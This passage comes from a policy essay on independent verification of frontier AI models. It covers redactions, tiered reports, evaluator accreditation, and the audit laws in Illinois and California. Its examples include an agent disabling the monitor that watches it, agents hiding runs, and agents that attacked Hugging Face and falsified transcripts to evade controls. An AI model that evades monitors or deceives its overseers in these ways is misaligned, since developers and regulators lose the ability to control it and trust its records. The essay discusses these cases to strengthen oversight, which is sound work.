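That argument is stronger for hiding methods than for hiding their effects. A competitor can't copy a training technique from the sentence "research is going about twice as fast as a year ago". Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions. But news that an approach works can encourage a rival to try it, so the boundary between methods and effects is not always clear. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to withhold.

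The case for editorial independence is that a fact can be both a trade secret and a warning. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. If the developer decides these disputes, it has a strong incentive to classify bad news as secret, especially when it is preparing to sell shares at a trillion-dollar valuation. The evaluator usually can't prove that it has done so, because the proof would be in the redacted text.

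On balance, developers should be able to withhold details that would help competitors or attackers, but not the conclusions, the level of confidence in them or the fact that an incident occurred. Developers should not redact information because it could lower their share price. Redactions should lapse after a year unless the developer gives a new reason, because a method that was secret in one generation of models may be common knowledge by the next.

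Anthropic's November redactions are a poor guide to how its new terms will work. Anthropic made them under an earlier arrangement that let it redact any non-public information, and McCandlish says the project was separate from the embedded programme.

### Reports for different readers

An evaluator can avoid some of these arguments by writing more than one version of a report. ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public needs enough to understand the result, but not material that would help someone misuse the model. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, can receive more under suitable controls. The developer may need everything, including the exact weaknesses, so that it can fix them.

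Suppose an evaluator finds that an agent can disable the monitor that watches it. The versions might differ like this:

| Reader | What the report contains |
|---|---|
| Public | The agent disabled the monitor in 12 of 200 runs. The report describes the type of task and the evaluator's confidence, but not the method. |
| Trusted body | The same result, with a general description of the method and a selection of transcripts. |
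| Developer | The same result, with every command the agent used and all 200 transcripts. |

The conclusions, scores and stated confidence should be identical in every version of the report. The technical reviewer should compare the versions and sign a statement that these match, because an evaluator could otherwise warn the developer privately while reassuring everyone else. The public version can also include a hash of the full report, so that a regulator or court that obtains the full report years later can check that nobody has altered it.

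When test questions must stay confidential, ISED suggests that the evaluator explain how it created and validated them, and perhaps supply invented examples. Readers can then judge whether the questions were sensible without learning how to make a weapon.

METR used a version of this approach for its report on four companies in early 2026. It first prepared a private report for each company, the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report afterwards. The advantage of this order is that the companies cleared facts before they had a public text whose tone they might want to change. Its weakness is that a company could guess which facts would support an unwelcome conclusion and refuse to clear them.

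### Stating what the redactions changed

Evaluators often promise to say whether redactions affected their conclusions, as SecureBio does under AEF-1. This promise combines two questions: whether the public conclusion matches the one the evaluator reached with all the evidence, and whether readers can still check it. In METR's November assessment, Anthropic left the main conclusions intact but removed most of the best evidence for them. A statement that "redactions did not affect our conclusions" would have been accurate, but readers would not have learned from it how much they were taking on trust.

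METR avoided this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Its review of Anthropic's risk report, published the same day, also described every redaction that was important to METR's conclusions. A count of the redactions would have been much less useful, because removing one number can matter more than removing 40 names.

A statement for a fictional report might read:

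> Developer A removed three passages. Two contained customers' names and do not affect our findings. The third contained the main evidence for our conclusion that the monitor would miss a careful agent. The redaction has not changed our conclusion, but readers cannot check it from this report. Our reviewer read the unredacted text and agreed with the conclusion. We objected to the third redaction, but the arbitrator upheld it until 1 June next year.

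If a developer removes a conclusion, the evaluator should at least be able to say so. The evaluator may also have to withhold the rest of the report, because publishing only the favourable parts could mislead readers more than publishing nothing.

### Keeping the sign-off apart from the release decision

An evaluator who signs a report vouches for its findings. Whoever releases the model has to weigh those findings against everything else, including risks the evaluator never examined. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, but its testing focused on capabilities rather than alignment and did not test the model's use in biology. If OpenAI had treated METR's signature as permission to release Sol, METR would have been approving the model without having studied some of its risks.

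*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that evaluators issue their findings whether favourable or not, and that each finding apply only to a stated version, set of uses and operating environment. Evaluators would also state what they left out and how that limits their conclusions. After release, customers will use the model outside those limits, in ways that nobody tested.

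Combining the two decisions would also put pressure on evaluators to change their findings. Each day of delay can cost a developer a great deal of money, so the developer would keep pressing an evaluator whose signature was holding up a release. Some evaluators would give in, while others would exaggerate small doubts to avoid blame for a later accident. If an accident did happen, the evaluator would have its own approval to defend, so it would be a poor choice to investigate the accident.

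The timing of a sign-off before release often wouldn't work either. METR published its review of the Opus 4.6 report on 12 March 2026, after the model had been in public use for weeks. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion without those weeks of use, and a reviewer who had to sign before the release would not have had that evidence.

A developer can ignore an evaluator who has no power to stop a release. A private programme can make this harder by requiring a named executive to sign a separate release decision, confirm that they have read the full, unredacted report, and answer each unfavourable finding in writing. The contract could also forbid a release until the evaluator has delivered its report, whatever the report concludes. The developer then couldn't skip the evaluation, and would gain nothing by pressing for a favourable verdict, because it could release the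 model with an unfavourable one. The power to block a release because of the evaluation's findings should belong to a public authority, whose decisions the developer can challenge in court.

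## Checking the evaluators from outside

A private programme can appoint a reviewer, an arbitrator and an escrow agent, but the developer and the evaluator choose all of them. If both want an uncontroversial result, they can choose people who will deliver one. Even if the programme is honest, any evidence it offers of its honesty comes from its own members. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that an evaluator cannot credibly certify its own staff, methods or official status, so someone else must certify them.

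Unlike the evaluators it checks, an outside body doesn't depend on developers to invite it back, though its judgment isn't necessarily better. It also sees the work of many evaluators, so it can notice if one is consistently more lenient than the rest.

### What an outside body can do

*Accreditation* is a formal decision that an organisation is competent to do a certain kind of work. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends granting it by category, so that an evaluator accredited to assess AI tutors in classrooms could not automatically assess hacking skills. An accreditor can already check an evaluator's expertise and quality procedures, but it can't yet require approved test methods for most questions because researchers have validated too few. It should not run evaluations itself, since that would create a conflict of interest.

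People's qualifications are weak evidence of how carefully they work on an ordinary day. Forensic laboratories therefore give their analysts samples with known answers, and an AI accreditor could similarly hide transcripts with known cheating in an evaluator's normal workload. If the evaluator caught the cheating in 6 of 10 planted transcripts, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. If it caught 60 of 100, the range would narrow to about 50% to 70%. The accreditor would need results from several evaluations before it could rank evaluators. The planted transcripts would also have to look real, because evaluators, like AI models, may behave better when they recognise a test.

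*Inspection* means examining finished evaluations. Under the same proposal, inspectors would review a random selection, along with the evaluations that had the highest stakes or had drawn credible complaints. They would accept each evaluation, accept it with corrections or find it materially deficient. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense.

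Complaints can reveal things the files don't, such as a director telling her staff to leave a question out. The people most likely to know about this are junior employees, who have a lot to lose by reporting it. Illinois now forbids developers from retaliating against safety staff who report violations of its new AI law, and evaluators' employees need similar protection.

A *second assessment* uses one or more accredited evaluators that took no part in the original work. *Key Institutional Considerations* calls this group a skilled IVO panel. The administrator of a common fund would choose the panel and pay it from a protected reserve, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto the work. If the developer had already withdrawn the checkpoint, the panel would have to re-score the stored transcripts.

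Under the proposal, the panel would hear a company's objections to findings about its own product. But a company has little reason to object to a favourable finding, so if only companies could start a second assessment, nearly all the corrections would be in their favour. The oversight body should also order second assessments of some favourable reports.

Withdrawing an evaluator's recognition is the heaviest penalty, and an oversight body may be reluctant to use it. If only two evaluators can test for biological dangers, removing one gives the other a monopoly. A pause on new assignments is a more credible threat. Whichever penalty the body imposes, it should list the past reports that are now in doubt.

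These powers have to be used. In Gujarat, the threat of losing certification did not prevent widespread false reporting.

### Two models of independence

ISO/IEC 17020 is an international standard for organisations that inspect products, installations and processes. Its 2012 edition divides them into three types:

- *Type A* bodies are independent of everyone who designs, makes, supplies, owns or uses the items they inspect.
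- *Type B* bodies are a separate part of an organisation that does one of those things, and they inspect only for that organisation.
- *Type C* bodies also have such ties but may inspect for other customers, provided they keep the conflicting responsibilities apart.

METR would probably count as Type A, and a developer's own testing team as Type B if it were separate enough from the engineers. Faculty looks closest to Type C when it tests Claude, because its owner, Accenture, sells services built on Claude. The labels would be useful in system cards, where "third-party" can currently describe any of these arrangements. However, they only describe an organisation's ties to the product, so a Type A body could still depend on one client for most of its income.

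The United States took a different approach to financial auditors after Enron collapsed. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects firms annually if they audit more than 100 public companies and at least once every three years otherwise. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board.

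Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI. The government would give final approval to its standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This kind of inspection suits AI evaluation better than the ISO types because it examines the judgement calls through which a conflict of interest affects a report. Inspectors would have a harder job than in accounting, because AI evaluation lacks accounting's settled rules for what a competent audit includes.

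### What the enacted laws require

Neither Illinois nor California requires developers to hire an evaluator approved by a public body. Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor, but no public body has to approve the auditor. California will approve evaluators, but hiring one is voluntary.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom approved California's SB 813 on 9 September. The table compares the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* with the California text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

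| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers use an evaluator? | Yes, every year from 2028, if they have revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 operations | No |
| Who approves the evaluator? | Nobody; the developer chooses it | The state's Government Operations Agency, under criteria due by 2028 |
| Independence | Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and pay may not depend on the result | The agency must consider whether the evaluator is free of the developer's control; pay must be at market rates and may not depend on the result |
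| Access | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents | No right of access |
| Publication | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The evaluator reports yearly to the state on its methods and funding, with no duty to publish findings about a particular model |

#### Illinois

In the Illinois audit, the auditor checks whether the developer has published a framework for managing catastrophic risks, followed it and met related duties. The audit does not include testing an AI agent. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks, but the Act does not set a minimum number of outside tests. An auditor could therefore find a developer fully compliant if it gave outside evaluators four days with a model and had promised no more in its framework.

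The independence rule leaves some important cases open. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's business with Anthropic would disqualify Accenture. A shareholding plainly would, but repeat fees would not, because the Act expressly allows the developer to pay.

The access rule lets the auditor see a wide range of documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. The developer also redacts and publishes the report. It may remove only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify each removal as far as those concerns permit. But the copy it must send to state officials is also redacted, so they will find it hard to tell whether the justifications are true.

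The Act does make the audit easier to judge in other ways. The report must name everyone who worked on it, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe the method, and the lead auditor must sign it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. Even the higher penalty is at most 0.6% of a covered developer's annual revenue, so embarrassment may deter developers more than the fine does.

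#### California and Connecticut

California's agency must write procedures for suspending an evaluator or ending its designation. The procedures must cover false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, security lapses, failure to follow appropriate standards and any conduct that casts doubt on the evaluator's integrity or competence. The statute doesn't mention inspections or complaints, but the agency will probably need both to discover such failures.

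According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft of the bill would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing proved otherwise. Under the enacted version, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The change is sensible because the presumption would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

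CalMatters reports that a companion law, AB 1405, requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. The law also includes standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A registry will help developers find auditors and let the public see who they are, but registration is weaker evidence of competence than designation under SB 813.

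Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, creates a pilot that lets the state select up to five expert-led IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. Companies take part voluntarily. *Key Institutional Considerations* reports that a verified company can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Connecticut will therefore need to watch for the pressure on evaluators that California reduced by dropping its presumption.

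### Proposals and voluntary commitments

Two federal proposals would combine the halves that Illinois and California have separated. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed through the Department of Commerce. A discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also provides for audits twice a year. It would override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This protection would stop developers from suing evaluators to punish them for criticism, but it would also shield careless evaluators. Neither proposal had become law by October 2026.

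Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Under the Code, signatories should have qualified outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. A developer is exempt if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer may also fail to find one because it offers poor terms. The Code does little to rule out poor terms because its standard of "appropriate" access is undefined.

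President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). No law backs the accord. *Key Institutional Considerations* warns that endorsing self-regulation in this way could weaken independent verification. A company that appoints a lenient auditor could still claim to have kept its promise.

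### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can meet the same legal requirement even if one is much more thorough than the other. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What a reader can conclude | Reliance on the developer's word | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves | Heavy | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
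| AAL-2 | Also how well the company manages its risks | Less, because the auditor sees more non-public information | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Whether claims hold across the company's relevant systems, processes and risks | Little, although the auditor can't fully rule out deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Least | Not yet feasible |

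Suppose a developer claims that no agent has disabled its monitor during internal use. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the monitor herself but trust the developer's incident log. At AAL-2, she might also interview the staff who handle alerts and compare their accounts with the log. At AAL-3, she would look for teams that run agents without the monitor. At AAL-4, she would have to establish that nobody had hidden runs or altered records before she arrived.

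Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and early pilots to change this. The technical difficulty is clearest with hidden runs. To rule them out, an auditor needs a record of everything the company's computers did, and the company must be unable to alter it. An auditor of a whole company is unlikely to find a second record as convenient as the agents' message board in the Hugging Face investigation.

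These audits are hard to organise partly because of their scale. An auditor at these levels has to examine software, hardware and management decisions across an entire company, and even METR is far smaller than the laboratories it assesses. The company would also have to give the auditor access to some of its most closely guarded systems.

An audit at any level can go out of date within days. Under the same proposal, each finding would list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when one of them fails, for instance because the developer has changed the model's safeguards.

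### Too few evaluators

The pool of qualified evaluators is small, and *Key Institutional Considerations* notes that it overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors. Oversight could worsen the shortage, since evaluators who become inspectors are no longer available for testing. If a law required ten developers to be assessed twice a year, evaluators would have to complete 20 assessments a year on top of their pre-release work.

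Some of the work doesn't require scarce specialists. Accountants and security auditors can check whether a manager approved a release or whether former employees still have access to a model. Small evaluators can also form a consortium, with one member responsible for the whole report. The Illinois audits don't start until 2028, which gives firms time to train people. These measures won't quickly produce more experts in deception by AI models, so inspectors should begin with a few high-stakes evaluations.

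### Capture by the industry

An oversight body is captured when it serves the companies it is supposed to help control, and there are some grounds for concern about this in Illinois and California. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) reports that SB 315 passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to 0 with the backing of AI companies. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that concerns from Anthropic and others led to amendments on auditors' qualifications, audit content and the protection of company secrets. In California, the working groups that help develop the criteria for evaluators must include engineers from competing AI companies.

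Industry support doesn't show that a law is weak, because a company that already pays for outside scrutiny has an honest reason to want its rivals to do the same. Legislators need advice from people who know how these systems work. The Illinois amendments also answered concerns from Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency, and California's working groups must include AI safety experts.

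Shared beliefs are harder to guard against than lobbying, because inspectors who come from the same small community as evaluators and developers may overlook the same problems. Developers can advise on the criteria, but they should not vote on them or on who meets them. Randomly choosing which evaluations to inspect also helps, because a friendly official can't steer inspectors away from an awkward case.

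### Box-ticking

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a senior manager will "consider" outside test results before each release. An auditor finds meeting records showing that the manager considered them for two minutes, and reports that the developer complied. Illinois asks auditors to recommend better ways to ensure compliance, but not to assess whether the framework itself is any good.

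An outside auditor checking an evaluator would have few agreed standards to use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that most standards for managing AI risks were written for narrow systems, before general-purpose models appeared. They also find little stable scientific consensus on the newer risks. If a regulator fixed a checklist now, evaluators might still be following it after it was widely known to be inadequate.

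A checklist item on who had tested the network boundary might have prevented the incidents in Irregular's test environments. For harder questions, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods, change the scope when problems emerge and judge companies against industry best practice as well as their own policies. A report could give separate opinions on whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework is adequate. If no reliable method exists for judging adequacy, the auditor should say so and give no opinion on it.

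### Catastrophic risk and everyday harm

Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. *Key Institutional Considerations* argues that laws focused on such risks neglect the more common harms that arise when organisations use AI. The same model can draft emails and screen job applicants, and testing it before release will reveal little about whether a particular employer's screening is fair. The example is a good one, although several of the paper's writers belong to organisations that evaluate AI and could gain work from a wider remit.

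The best argument for starting with irreversible harms is that evaluators are scarce. Other regulators already deal with unfair hiring, and the paper accepts that many AI tools don't need independent verification. A broader system is also possible. Connecticut's pilot assesses AI systems against a wider set of harms, and Brundage and colleagues include ordinary errors, data theft and emotional dependence on AI in the scope of their audits.

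A high reporting threshold can also exclude warning signs from the most advanced models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face killed nobody, so under Illinois's definitions a developer would probably have to report a similar attack only if its agents had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Falsified transcripts might meet that test, but the developer would be the first to decide whether they did. A duty to report any unauthorised action by an agent against a real outside system would be easier to apply and would give evaluators the details in time to change their own tests.
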